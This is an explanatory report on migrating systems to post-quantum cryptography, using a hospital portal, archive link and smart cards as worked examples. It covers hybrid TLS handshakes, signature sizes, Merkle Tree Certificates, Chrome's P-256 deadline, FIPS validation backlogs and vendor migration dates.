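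The lasting remedy is to switch off the old algorithm once nobody needs it. Agile systems often fall short here because removing an algorithm, unlike adding one, may cut off a customer or an old machine. The plan for adding an algorithm should therefore include a date for removing the one it replaces, and someone should check the logs before that date to see who still uses it.

### Replacing an algorithm in the patient portal

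When a patient logs in, the hospital's portal issues a token, a short message that identifies the patient to eight other applications. The portal signs these tokens with RSA-2048, and the hospital wants to switch to ML-DSA-44.

Suppose the designers expected such a change. Each token identifies the key that signed it, the applications fetch current public keys from the portal, and a central policy lists the algorithms they may accept. The hospital would then proceed as follows:

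1. Update the cryptographic library on the portal and all eight applications.
2. Add ML-DSA-44 to the policy and publish the new public key beside the RSA key.
3. Send a test token to each application and fix any that reject it.
4. Change the portal's signing setting to ML-DSA-44.
5. When the last RSA token has expired, perhaps an hour later, remove RSA from the policy and withdraw its key.

Nobody has to rewrite an application, and if something breaks at step 4, an administrator can change the setting back. Most of the work is testing, which might take a few weeks.

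The policy also prevents a downgrade. Several token libraries once trusted the algorithm label on the token, so an attacker could label a token as unsigned and the application would let them in. An application should check the label against its own list of permitted algorithms and reject any token whose algorithm isn't on it.

Now suppose the programmers wrote the RSA function and the public key into each application. The tokens have no label, and a database stores signatures in a fixed 256-byte field, the size of an RSA-2048 signature. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes. The staff have to find every copy of the key, rewrite and test eight applications, and enlarge the field. They also have to switch everything on the same night, because the applications have no way to distinguish old tokens from new ones.

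If one of the eight comes from a supplier that updates its software twice a year, the other seven may have to wait for it. The hospital could instead put a gateway in front of that application to check the new tokens and replace them with old ones. The application would still trust RSA, so the hospital would have to block every other route to it. The whole job could easily take a year.

Even the well-designed portal might fail if its signature algorithm had to be replaced a second time. If a better lattice attack forced the hospital to abandon ML-DSA, the approved alternative would be a hash-based signature such as SLH-DSA-128s. Each signature is 7,856 bytes, which becomes 10,475 characters when encoded as text for a web request, and many web servers reject any header longer than about 8,000 characters. Signing each token would also be slow. The hospital would probably have to keep the tokens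 on its own servers and give each browser a short random number instead. The hospital can test for the length problem today by sending the portal a dummy token of that length.

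## Installing new key exchange and new signatures

Post-quantum key exchange (TLS's term for key establishment) already protects much of the web's traffic, but some connections silently fall back to the old algorithms. Post-quantum signatures are less widely used. Certificates that contain them are so large that browser makers plan to replace the certificate format instead of adding the new signatures to the old one.

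### A hybrid handshake, step by step

Most web connections that use ML-KEM pair it with X25519, the key-exchange method based on Curve25519. In memorandum M-26-15, the White House describes this hybrid in three steps. When a patient's browser connects to the hospital's portal, they look like this:

1. The browser sends a ClientHello message listing the algorithms it supports. The message includes a 1,184-byte ML-KEM-768 public key and a 32-byte X25519 public key, 1,216 bytes in all.
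2. The portal picks the hybrid and replies with a ServerHello. It uses the browser's ML-KEM key to produce a secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext, generates a 32-byte X25519 key of its own, and sends the ciphertext and the key, 1,120 bytes in all.
3. Both sides now have the same two secrets, one from each method, and derive their AES keys from the two together.

TLS then has a fourth step, which the memorandum leaves out. The portal sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange so the browser can tell it from an impostor. The hybrid doesn't change this step, which usually still relies on RSA or elliptic curves.

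(The memorandum also says that both sides generate a public and a private key for each method. With ML-KEM, only the browser does.)

With X25519 alone, each side would send 32 bytes, so the hybrid adds 2,272 bytes to each connection. Sending the extra bytes takes less than two milliseconds at 10 megabits per second, which no patient will notice. At 100 kilobits per second, the speed of some links to remote sensors, it takes about 0.2 seconds, which may matter if the sensor reconnects every minute.

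By Martin's figure, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses post-quantum key exchange. A few companies control most browsers and much of the server software, so they could switch on ML-KEM for most users without asking each site's owner. The figure is weak evidence about connections like the hospital's archive link, where neither end is a browser and two organizations have to schedule the change themselves.

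### The case for and against hybrids

NIST permits, but does not require, hybrid schemes that stay secure even if only the approved component does. IR 8547 covers hybrid key establishment and hybrid signatures separately.

The best argument for hybrids is that new algorithms sometimes fail. Google and Cloudflare tried a scheme called SIKE on real connections in 2019, and in 2022 researchers broke it on an ordinary computer in about an hour. Because the companies had paired SIKE with X25519, the break did not expose that traffic. In Moody's 2024 thread, Ericsson's John Mattsson predicted that the telecoms industry would use hybrids everywhere, as the French security agency ANSSI requires. He worried more about the software than the mathematics, because many early implementations had serious bugs and companies would have to put the first available ones into production to meet NIST's 2035 date.

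Mike Gardiner replied that hybrids give attackers more to attack. He expected the extra complexity to cause exploitable bugs, and asked whether "a few years of utility" would be worth it. Mattsson compared this argument to claiming that trousers are less secure with two suspenders because an attacker has two to cut.

Mattsson is right about the mathematics, since an attacker who breaks one half of a hybrid still lacks the other secret. But Gardiner has a point about code, because a memory error in either half may let an attacker take over the whole server, which the other algorithm can't prevent. A hybrid is therefore a good choice in a widely used library that many people have tested, but a worse one in software that a small supplier has written for itself.

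Hybrids also mean a second migration, because someone will eventually want to remove the elliptic curve. In TLS this should take little more than a configuration change, but a device with fixed algorithms will keep the curve until it is scrapped. The White House calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to evaluate the tradeoffs thoroughly. That is good advice for an agency designing its own protocol but overcautious for TLS, where browsers and libraries already include the hybrid.

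A narrower dispute concerns how to combine the two secrets. In SP 800-227, NIST encourages methods that preserve ML-KEM's protection against altered ciphertexts. A commenter in the forum thread *SP 800-227 is published* accepts encouragement alone for now, because the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that NIST still allows lack that protection, but wants NIST to require the stronger methods after 2035, when NIST no longer allows those older methods. TLS users don't have to choose a method, but a buyer of a product with its own protocol should ask the supplier which one it uses.

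NSA long trusted the CNSA 2.0 algorithms on their own and accepted hybrids mainly where a protocol needed one to work. It most likely approved ML-KEM with Curve25519 recently because most software already has this version, and an agency in a hurry can't wait for vendors to build another.

The December warning slightly weakens the argument for keeping X25519 as insurance. If the undisclosed attack works on 256-bit curves, the connection's security depends almost entirely on ML-KEM. For the archive link, the hospital could pair ML-KEM-1024 with the larger curve P-384, a combination OpenSSL has supported since version 3.5. Each side would send 1,665 bytes for the key exchange.

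### SSH and VPNs

Administrators use SSH to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, has used ML-KEM-768 with X25519 by default since version 10.0 in April 2025, so updating both ends is often enough. NIST's FAQ mentions log entries such as "ssh-ed25519", which show the type of key the server signs with but not whether the connection uses ML-KEM.

Many VPNs between offices use a protocol called IKEv2, which has trouble with large first messages because some network equipment drops them when they arrive in pieces. The standard solution is to run an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange first and then add ML-KEM in a second, encrypted exchange, whose messages IKEv2 can split up itself. If either gateway doesn't support the second exchange, they may connect with the elliptic-curve exchange alone unless an administrator has made ML-KEM compulsory.

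### Why signatures take more work

A new signature algorithm gives no protection until everyone who checks signatures stops accepting the old one, so many systems may have to change together.

When a nurse logs in with one of the hospital's smart cards, for example, a server sends the card a random number, the card signs it, and the server checks the signature against the card's certificate. To replace RSA, the hospital needs cards whose chips can run ML-DSA. Its certificate authority needs a hardware security module (HSM, a tamper-resistant device that stores private keys) that supports ML-DSA. The computers that check the cards and the older applications that accept them all need the authority's new root certificate and software that can process it.

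The hospital has to update the checking software first, then issue the new cards, and switch off RSA only after the last old card is out of use. If it issues the cards first, half the applications will reject the nurses' new cards. During the overlap, the HSM and the card system have to handle old and new keys side by side, a capability that the White House also asks of agencies.

Some enrollment systems will also need a redesign. To get a certificate, an applicant normally proves possession of the private key by signing the request with it. Mike Ounsworth pointed out in Moody's thread that many RSA systems do this even with keys meant only for encryption, which works because the same RSA key can be used for both encryption and signing. An ML-KEM key cannot sign, so an organization that issues certificates for encrypted email will need another way for staff to prove that a key is theirs.

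Hybrid signatures can ease the overlap between old and new algorithms. The signer signs the same data with both, and the White House says the verifier must validate both signatures. Pairing ML-DSA-44 with P-256 produces a 2,484-byte signature, only 64 bytes longer than ML-DSA-44 alone, but the organization then has to manage two keys.

*Hybrid Signature Spectrums* (Hale, Connolly and Driscoll, 2026) classifies the design goals of hybrid signature schemes. Backward compatibility, which lets an old program check the RSA signature and ignore the post-quantum one, conflicts with the goal of making the two signatures inseparable. If an old program accepts the RSA signature by itself, an attacker who can forge RSA can leave out the post-quantum signature.

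Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple's root program has committed to composite algorithms for the email standard S/MIME. These hybrids join an old and a new algorithm into one. People keep signed messages for years and can't easily sign them again, so protection against a flaw in either algorithm matters more for email than for a web connection that lasts a few minutes.

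### Chrome's deadline for P-256

An upcoming change in Chrome will test how quickly the web can change signatures, although only from one old algorithm to another. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google followed this with a root program policy dated December 4.

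A certificate authority's root key usually signs an intermediate certificate, whose key then signs the website's certificate. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that Chrome will check the root and intermediate keys but, for now, not the site's own key. The rule covers only public certificate authorities, so the archive link's certificate, which the hospital's own authority issued, is exempt.

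Hurst counted 340 certificates with P-256 keys among the authorities that Chrome trusts. They belong to eight of the 43 organizations in Chrome's program, but about 23% of all unexpired web certificates depend on them (Google's figure is about 25%). Google's certificate authority accounts for 15 of those 23 percentage points. All nine of its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256, so it has to prepare replacements. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, uses P-384 and is not affected.

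Most site owners will have little to do, because nearly all the affected certificates expire before March 15 and the certificate authority or hosting company can issue the next one from a different chain. The hospital should still check the certificate chains for the portal and the website in January, when there is time to fix a mistake.

Switching from P-256 to P-384 is easy compared with switching to PQC, because browsers already support P-384 and its signatures are only 32 bytes longer. But certificate authorities have 102 days to do it, at a time when many companies freeze changes to their systems. Authorities without a second certificate chain ready will have a lot of work to do.

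The rule is also the strongest public clue so far about the undisclosed weaknesses. A quantum computer would break P-256 and P-384 alike. According to Hurst, that is why Google's authority chose P-256, which is smaller and faster. A hurried move to P-384 makes sense only as a defense against an attack that runs on ordinary computers and affects P-256 much more. Hurst had doubted Valsorda's reading of NSA's list but now thinks Chrome's rule supports it. He adds that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has described a significant advance in non-quantum attacks on at least one widely used public-key system. Nobody has said publicly which system it is.

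That is enough reason for the hospital to take some simple precautions. Google strongly encourages site owners to move their own keys off P-256 too, and the hospital can do this for the portal at the next renewal. If the archive company needs months to install ML-KEM, the two could switch their existing connection from P-256 to P-384 this week. This might stop whatever the agencies are worried about now, though a future quantum computer could still read the recorded traffic.

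### The size of a post-quantum web handshake

In an ordinary web handshake, the server sends three signatures and two public keys. One signature covers the handshake, one is on the site's certificate and one is on the intermediate certificate. The keys belong to the site and the intermediate authority, since the browser already has the root's key.

With P-256, three signatures and two public keys take 3 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 320 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, they take 3 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 9,884 bytes, about 31 times as much. Most sites also send two signatures from public certificate logs, which let outsiders spot certificates that an authority should not have issued. If the logs used ML-DSA-44 too, the total would be 14,724 bytes.

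A server can usually send about 14,600 bytes before it has to wait for the browser to acknowledge them. The larger handshake would exceed that limit, so a distant patient would wait for an extra round trip, perhaps a tenth of a second, on each new connection. Chrome's engineers have proposed leaving out the intermediate certificate when the browser already has it. Under the proposal, which Google (2025) presented to certificate authorities, the browser would ask for a particular authority by number and the server would send only the site's own certificate, saving one key and one signature, or 3,732 bytes.

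| What the server sends | P-256 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 320 | 9,884 |
| Full chain and two log signatures | 448 | 14,724 |
| Chain without the intermediate | 192 | 6,152 |
| Merkle Tree Certificate, short form | 768 | 4,372 |

(All sizes are in bytes and leave out names, dates and formatting. The last row assumes a tree of about a million certificates.)

### Merkle Tree Certificates

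The Hacker News (2026) reported that Chrome's team has no immediate plan to accept ordinary web certificates with ML-DSA signatures from public certificate authorities, and is working with others on Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) instead.

An MTC uses the same kind of hash tree as SLH-DSA. Suppose an authority issues certificates to four sites, A, B, C and D. It hashes each certificate, then hashes the results for A and B together and the results for C and D together. It then hashes those two values into one, the tree head. As SC Media explains, the authority signs only the tree head, which can represent millions of certificates.

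To prove that its certificate is in the tree, site A sends the hash of B's certificate and the combined hash for C and D. The browser hashes A's certificate, combines that hash with the ones it received, and checks that the final hash matches the tree head. In a tree with about a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the browser already has the tree head from a recent update, the server sends only the proof, the site's public key and one signature on the handshake, which total 4,372 bytes with ML-DSA-44. The tree also makes every certificate in it public, so the server no longer needs to send the separate log signatures.

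Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) says these handshakes will be smaller than today's. That is hard to reconcile with the sizes above unless the site keeps its own elliptic-curve key, in which case anyone who can break that key can still impersonate the site.

The saving also depends on browsers being up to date. A browser without the latest tree head needs signatures on it, and Ivezic reports that Apple will require three. If all three use ML-DSA-44, they add 7,260 bytes and bring the handshake to 11,632 bytes, more than the plain chain. A hospital that updates its browsers once a month may save little.

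Apple will also limit the certificates to seven days. Staff can't keep renewing certificates by hand that often, so the hospital needs software to do it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (February 2026) requires public certificate authorities to offer automated renewal from March 15, 2027. From the same date, new public web certificates may identify only servers, so an organization that also uses its web certificate to log in to a partner's system will need a second certificate from another source.

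The new format is moving quickly for an internet standard. Let's Encrypt chose MTCs in June. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) invited organizations to apply, starting in July, to have their test signers included in Chrome. On December 3, Google said that testing between different companies' software was under way and that it was working with authorities to make MTCs available "very early next year". Most other major browsers have also announced support.

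Chrome will run its quantum-resistant root program alongside the existing one, so an attacker with a forged elliptic-curve certificate could still impersonate a site that has an MTC. Google plans to let sites opt in to downgrade protection, after which Chrome would accept only quantum-resistant certificates for them. The hospital should try MTCs on its public website first. It should opt in for the portal only after automatic renewal has worked for some months, because a site that has opted in can't fall back on an old certificate if something breaks.

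Private systems do not have to wait for MTCs. Google (2026) expects Chrome to support ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures if they are issued by an organization's own certificate authority. The hospital can put ML-DSA certificates on the archive link and its internal sites once its certificate authority and software support them, possibly before the public portal has any.

### Code signing

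A software maker has to change the key it signs with, the programs that check its signatures, and the root key those programs trust. It usually first sends users an update containing the new checking code and root key, then puts both an old and a new signature on each release, and finally stops accepting the old one. The maker should send the first update soon, because that update is protected only by an old signature.

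Old software is the hardest part. Ounsworth told NIST that an ordinary Windows computer probably has program files from 2008 that still run well. Their makers may no longer exist, and nobody else can sign the files again on their behalf. If Windows rejected all RSA signatures, these programs could stop working. If it kept accepting them, a forger could sign new malware and date it 2008.

An organization can solve this for itself by listing the hashes of every old program it trusts and signing the list with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. Its computers can then run the listed files and reject anything else that has only an old signature. The organization has to make the list before forging the old signatures becomes practical, because after that it could not tell real files from fakes.

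### Federal identity cards

Federal employees log in to computers and open doors with identity cards, which use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures to prove who holds them. M-26-15 gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and manages much of what agencies use, 60 days to set up a working group on moving federal identity systems to PQC. GSA is also testing cards and readers with agencies that volunteer.

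Under FIPS 201, NIST's standard for federal identity cards, a card can be valid for up to six years. One that an agency issues in December 2026 may therefore be valid until December 2032, a year after the deadline for post-quantum signatures on priority systems. If its chip can't accept new algorithms, the agency will have to replace the card early.

Switching to ML-DSA-44 would slow door checks that use contactless cards, which send data at a basic rate of 106 kilobits per second. With RSA-2048, the keys and signatures for one check come to about 768 bytes and take 0.06 seconds to send. With ML-DSA-44, they come to 6,152 bytes and take nearly half a second, not counting the time the chip needs to sign. This delay is tolerable at an office door but annoying at a gate where hundreds of people arrive at once. Card readers could avoid most of it by storing copies of the certificates, so that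 the card sends only the signature.

Agencies must also buy their door systems from GSA's list of approved products, so they can't buy a reader that supports ML-DSA until GSA has approved it.

### Where deployments fail

An ordinary network packet holds about 1,500 bytes, so a ClientHello with a 1,216-byte hybrid key usually takes two packets. TLS has always allowed the message to be split, but some servers and firewalls are built to receive all of it in the first packet. In Moody's thread, Loganaden Velvindron asked NIST to add advice on finding and fixing such equipment, because it misreads the large message and downgrades the connection to the older algorithms.

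A downgraded connection is harder to notice than a failed one because it works normally and nobody complains. The patient sees the usual padlock while an eavesdropper records traffic protected only by elliptic-curve key exchange.

Larger signatures will make such failures more common. Tech Times reports that handshakes above 10 kilobytes break roughly 5% of connections on real networks, and a plain ML-DSA-44 chain exceeds 10 kilobytes once it includes names and dates. If the portal has 10,000 logins a day, about 500 would fail. Few hospitals would accept that, so these failures are probably a better argument for MTCs than the added delay is.

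### Testing whether a connection is protected

A setting that says "ML-KEM enabled" shows only that the server is willing to use it. The hospital can check the portal in several ways:

| Test | Result to look for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the server with pqcscan, one of the free tools on NIST's list | The hybrid appears among the supported methods | An old library or a wrong setting |
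| Connect while offering only the hybrid | The connection succeeds | Equipment on the route that mishandles large messages |
| Connect while offering only P-256 or X25519 | The connection fails, once the hospital has retired the old methods | An old algorithm that someone forgot to switch off |
| Capture the first two messages of a real connection | The server's reply contains 1,120 bytes of key data | A connection that fell back to an old algorithm |
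| Log the method that each connection uses | The hybrid's share stays steady or rises | A fallback that affects only some users |

A packet capture is the most direct test of which key exchange a connection uses. TLS sends its first two messages unencrypted, so anyone on the network can measure them. Many browsers send a spare 32-byte X25519 key along with the hybrid one, so a large ClientHello doesn't show which one the server will choose. The server's reply contains 1,120 bytes of key data if it chose the hybrid and 32 if it chose X25519 alone.

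The hospital should run these tests from the places where people connect. A scan from the server room may succeed while every ward computer falls back, because ward traffic passes through a firewall that decrypts it for inspection. Such a firewall splits each connection in two, and each half needs its own test. A website behind a company like Cloudflare also has two connections to test, since the visitor's connection to Cloudflare may use ML-KEM while Cloudflare's connection to the hospital's server does not.

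Continuous logging matters because a fallback can appear at any time. If the share of the portal's connections using the hybrid drops from 90% on Monday to 55% on Tuesday, someone probably updated a firewall.

Signatures need the opposite kind of test, one that checks whether the system refuses the old algorithm. Someone has to present an old RSA card after the cutoff date, or try to load firmware with only an RSA signature onto a spare pump. If the system accepts either one, the hospital isn't protected. A successful login with a new smart card shows only that the new algorithm works.

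## Buying validated products and how fast a migration can go

Federal agencies that use software implementing ML-KEM or ML-DSA need a version that has passed NIST's validation program, and only about 3% of validated modules include either algorithm. Buyers gained another option in November, when the widely used library OpenSSL got its certificate. But suppliers still have to build the certified library into their products, so many buyers will migrate more slowly than recommended in the December warning.

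### What the two checks prove

The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) tests whether code computes an algorithm correctly. A laboratory tells a NIST server which functions the vendor's code supports, such as ML-KEM-768 decapsulation, and the server generates test inputs for them. The code processes these inputs, and the laboratory returns the outputs for the server to compare with the correct answers. Because ML-KEM key generation normally uses fresh random numbers, the test supplies those too so that only one output is correct.

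Anyone can practice on NIST's free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate. By March 2026, NIST had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM, 81 of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, covers the whole module, meaning the library, chip or device that holds the keys and runs the algorithms. The vendor hires one of more than 20 accredited laboratories to test the module against FIPS 140-3. The checks include whether the module tests its own algorithms, controls who can use its keys and erases those keys properly. The program then reviews the laboratory's submission and decides whether to validate the module, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

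The certificate shows that one version of the module met the standard in the operating environments the laboratory tested, but the module can still have flaws. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon security chips, some of them in products with FIPS 140 certificates, had been generating weak RSA keys for years.

The certificate also does not show that a product uses the module. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that has built its own copy of OpenSSL into a program. Updating OpenSSL on the computer does not update the program's copy, so the buyer has to ask the manufacturer for a new build. One program may contain several copies, each handling a different task.

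### Few post-quantum modules, but a shorter queue

By early December, Hurst had found ML-KEM or ML-DSA in 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records. Twenty-two of them include ML-KEM, 14 include ML-DSA and 13 include both. Seventeen of the 23 are for software and six are for hardware security modules. Six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA date from November, so a buyer who last checked in the summer should check again. The figures leave out SLH-DSA, so a pump maker that wants to sign firmware with it should search for it separately.

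At the end of November, NIST listed 771 active certificates. An unofficial copy of its records from April, hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, had 1,084. Most of the drop probably comes from the retirement of the older standard, FIPS 140-2, whose certificates moved to a "historical" list on September 21 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep running a historical module if they accept the risk, but should not buy it for new systems. The certificate for OpenSSL 3.0, the version on the hospital's archive link, was among those that lapsed.

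The queue has shrunk too, from 331 modules in April to 182 on November 24. NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives the stage that each one has reached:

| Stage | Modules | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 12 | Laboratory pays a fee, then NIST assigns a reviewer |
| Under review | 72 | CMVP |
| Answering reviewers' comments | 50 | Laboratory, often with the vendor |
| Checking those answers | 20 | CMVP |
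| Waiting for resubmission | 15 | Laboratory or vendor |
| Payment or final steps | 5 | Varies |
| Details not shown | 8 | Unknown |

Few modules now wait long for a reviewer. Eight of the 12 in the first row had been there for less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been there since 2025. But 65 modules, more than a third of the queue, were waiting for a laboratory or vendor, so hiring more reviewers would not shorten their wait.

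NIST issued 97 certificates between September 1 and November 26, or about 34 a month. At that rate, it would take between five and six months to clear the queue of 182 modules. A new module will often take longer, because some of the 97 certificates were for existing modules rebranded by another company, which presumably need less review. The estimate also excludes the laboratory's work before a module joins the queue. OpenSSL, for example, released support for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025 and got its certificate 19 months later.

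Suppliers can't reliably predict when a module will be validated. SafeLogic submitted a post-quantum module on May 19 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still in the comment stage six months later. CIQ, which supports the Rocky Linux operating system, told SecurityBrief US that it expected validation of its NSS module in the second quarter of 2027. NIST issued the certificate on November 23, 2026, at least four months early.

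### NIST's staff losses and the order to speed up

NIST has shortened the validation queue despite losing staff. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), the agency had lost more than 700 jobs since President Trump took office in 2025. The laboratory responsible for validation had lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. A spending bill would also cut $13 million from NIST's laboratory programs.

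David Hawes, who manages the validation program, said early in 2026 that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. He said this progress was "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed. The 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days. Reviewers had to read hundreds of pages that software often couldn't search. NIST used to give this work to junior staff.

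Hawes wants to cut the review to days, partly through automation, but suggested this would be difficult with the staff he had. Faster reviews would help post-quantum modules as much as any others, and he considered clearing the queue the best way to get them validated sooner.

Executive Order 14412 directs NIST to revise the program's processes by December 19 to speed up validation. The order sets no maximum waiting time and applies only "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The backlog was already falling before President Trump signed the order in June, so its effect is hard to separate from that of earlier work. Even if the review took only days, the vendor's preparation and the laboratory's tests would still take time, and they make up much of the delay.

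### Waiting for a certificate or running newer code

Suppose a federal hospital has the same archive link. Its validated software offers only P-256, and the supplier's newer release supports ML-KEM but has no certificate yet. If the hospital waits for the certificate, anyone who records its nightly transfers in the meantime may be able to read them later. Installing the new release now would break the rules, because NIST treats unvalidated encryption as no encryption.

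A hybrid may let the hospital start using ML-KEM before its ML-KEM code is validated, because only one of the hybrid's two parts has to be approved. The hospital could use validated code for P-256 and add a second secret from ML-KEM code that is still awaiting validation. P-256 would satisfy the auditor, and ML-KEM would protect the recorded traffic. However, the December warning casts doubt on P-256, the validated part.

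*Updates on the wolfSSL PQ FIPS 140-3 efforts and the v7.0.0 module* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists the module's boundary, the hybrid mode, the platform and the build settings among the details that affect whether such a connection still counts as validated. The hospital should get the supplier's explanation in writing and show it to its auditor before switching anything on.

The certificate issued on November 13 may remove the problem for software based on OpenSSL. Suppliers can put their own name on that certificate if they leave the module unchanged. They must make a separate submission to add an operating environment that the laboratory didn't test.

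FedRAMP's rules for cloud services are somewhat looser. Under its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), providers may, should or must use a validated module, depending on the service's class. They can also use the module's "update stream", which FedRAMP defines as the latest patches, whether or not the changed software has been validated. This lets a provider fix a security flaw without waiting months for a new certificate.

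On October 5, FedRAMP added a note that excludes new algorithms from this exception. If an update adds ML-KEM to a provider's validated module, the provider can't treat ML-KEM as validated. So a service in the strictest class has to wait for a certificate that covers ML-KEM, or find a hybrid that its assessor accepts. Services in the other classes can decide based on risk, which in December 2026 should usually favor switching ML-KEM on.

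All providers have to document which modules protect federal data and whether they are validated, so an agency can ask for the list. In October, FedRAMP proposed further changes in RFC-0035 and took comments until November 17. Providers should plan around the current rules until FedRAMP adopts new ones.

### What to ask a supplier

CISA's list of product categories, published in January 2026, is a reasonable place to start. It separates categories in which products with post-quantum algorithms are widely available, such as cloud services and web browsers, from those still in transition, such as networking equipment. Cloudflare notes that CISA treats encryption and signatures as two migrations. A browser can belong to a "widely available" category because of ML-KEM while still relying on elliptic-curve certificates. Because the list covers only categories, buyers can't use it to check whether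 a particular product has a validation certificate.

NIST's FAQ links to an Australian government list of questions for suppliers. The hospital could begin with these:

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which certificate covers ML-KEM in the version we would buy? | A CMVP certificate number and the exact module version | "We use NIST-approved algorithms" |
| Did the laboratory test it on our operating system? | The name of the tested system, or a plain no | "It runs on any Linux" |
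| If you have no certificate, how far along are you? | The date of submission and the current stage on NIST's list | "Validation is under way" |
| Which connections use ML-KEM by default, and how can we check? | A list, with a log entry or test for each | "The product is quantum-safe" |
| When will it support post-quantum signatures? | A release and a date that you will put in the contract | "It's on our roadmap" |
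| Can an update replace the key and the algorithm that check firmware? | A demonstration, or a plain no and a replacement date | "Our hardware is crypto-agile" |

The evasive answers may all be true. SafeLogic's algorithms had CAVP certificates while its module was still in the queue, so a supplier in that position could correctly say that NIST had validated its algorithms, even though an agency would still have to wait for the module to be validated. A plain no is much more useful to the hospital than a vague yes, because the hospital can then look for another pump or negotiate a replacement.

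### Companies that moved their dates

Cloudflare (2026) made the most specific promise on December 3, when it moved its target for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. It plans to upgrade its own products and infrastructure by the end of that year, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade* (2026), and will require critical vendors to protect its data with PQC. It also aims to be ready to issue Merkle Tree Certificates by the end of March 2027, but Chrome must approve the company before browsers will trust the certificates. Cloudflare set no deadline for its customers' servers or for browsers.

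Cloudflare started early. It began preparing in 2019 and in 2022 turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves. Even if it meets its new target date, the migration will have taken eight years. Cloudflare's status page, which predates the new target, covers eight kinds of connection and lists key establishment as finished on seven and signatures on one. Cloudflare has about 13 months to do most of the work on signatures, which are the harder half of the migration.

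Anthropic and OpenAI signed the eight-company statement of December 2, which urged organizations to adopt PQC "as soon as possible" (Alspach, 2026, *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*). In a separate joint statement on December 5, the two companies brought their own move to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027. That is earlier than Cloudflare's date, but it applies to their own systems and doesn't help a customer whose other suppliers are slower.

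A purchasing plan should not rest on the titles of the other announcements. NIST's FAQ lists AWS, Google, IBM and Palo Alto Networks under the question of whether vendors have changed their targets, but Google's title refers only to supporting the government's guidance, and the AWS title only to accelerating adoption. Mozilla's title is about accelerating its own transition. Buyers should check each post for a date and a list of the products covered. In *‘The time to act is now’* (Kelly, 2026), a senior Amazon security executive urges organizations to prepare faster, which is advice to customers, not a delivery date.

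### Why most organizations will be slower

Cloudflare writes much of its own software and can update it centrally. The hospital can't do this for its pumps, and it shares the archive link with another company. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg suggests industries with hard-to-replace equipment send that equipment's traffic through quantum-safe tunnels. Two gateways could protect a pump's data this way as it crosses the hospital's network. The pump would still accept forged firmware, because the tunnel doesn't change how the pump checks signatures.

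The replacement of SHA-1, a hash function that most digital signatures once used, shows how long old equipment can delay a migration. Researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1 in 2005. NIST stopped allowing agencies to sign with it after 2013, browsers rejected certificates that used it in 2017, and NIST's deadline for ending its remaining uses is the end of 2030. In 2016, the payment company Worldpay needed an exception to keep about 10,000 card terminals working. Replacing SHA-1 was also easier than moving to post-quantum signatures, because it left signatures the same size.

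Estonia moved much faster in 2017, when about 760,000 of its identity cards turned out to contain the weak Infineon chips. The government learned of the flaw at the end of August and suspended the affected certificates in early November. Cardholders could switch to elliptic-curve keys from home because the chips already supported them, although the update service had trouble handling the demand. The hospital's smart cards could change almost as quickly if an update would let their chips run ML-DSA, but otherwise someone would have to print and hand out new cards.

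Money will also limit the pace. The White House's rough estimate of $7.1 billion for priority federal systems averages about $650 million a year from 2025 to 2035. If agencies had to do nearly all of that work between 2027 and 2030, they would need almost $1.8 billion a year, plus any extra cost of working faster. The executive order provides no money and depends on what Congress appropriates, but it tells officials to look for savings through shared purchasing, joint training and moving systems to the cloud.

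### Which steps can go faster

The inventory is one of the safer steps to shorten. AWS argues that trying to list everything first delays the migration, according to TechTargetジャパン's *「全部把握」が移行を遅らせる？* (2026), and recommends sorting systems by what they depend on and using managed services. AWS sells such services, so it has an interest in this advice, but starting before the list is complete makes sense for systems like the archive link, which the hospital already knows it has to change.

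Software can also do more of the work of finding cryptography. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes an internal AI tool that locates cryptography across the company's code and shows what depends on it. This works best for organizations that have their own source code. A hospital that buys nearly all its software will save more time by sending its questions to every supplier this month rather than one at a time.

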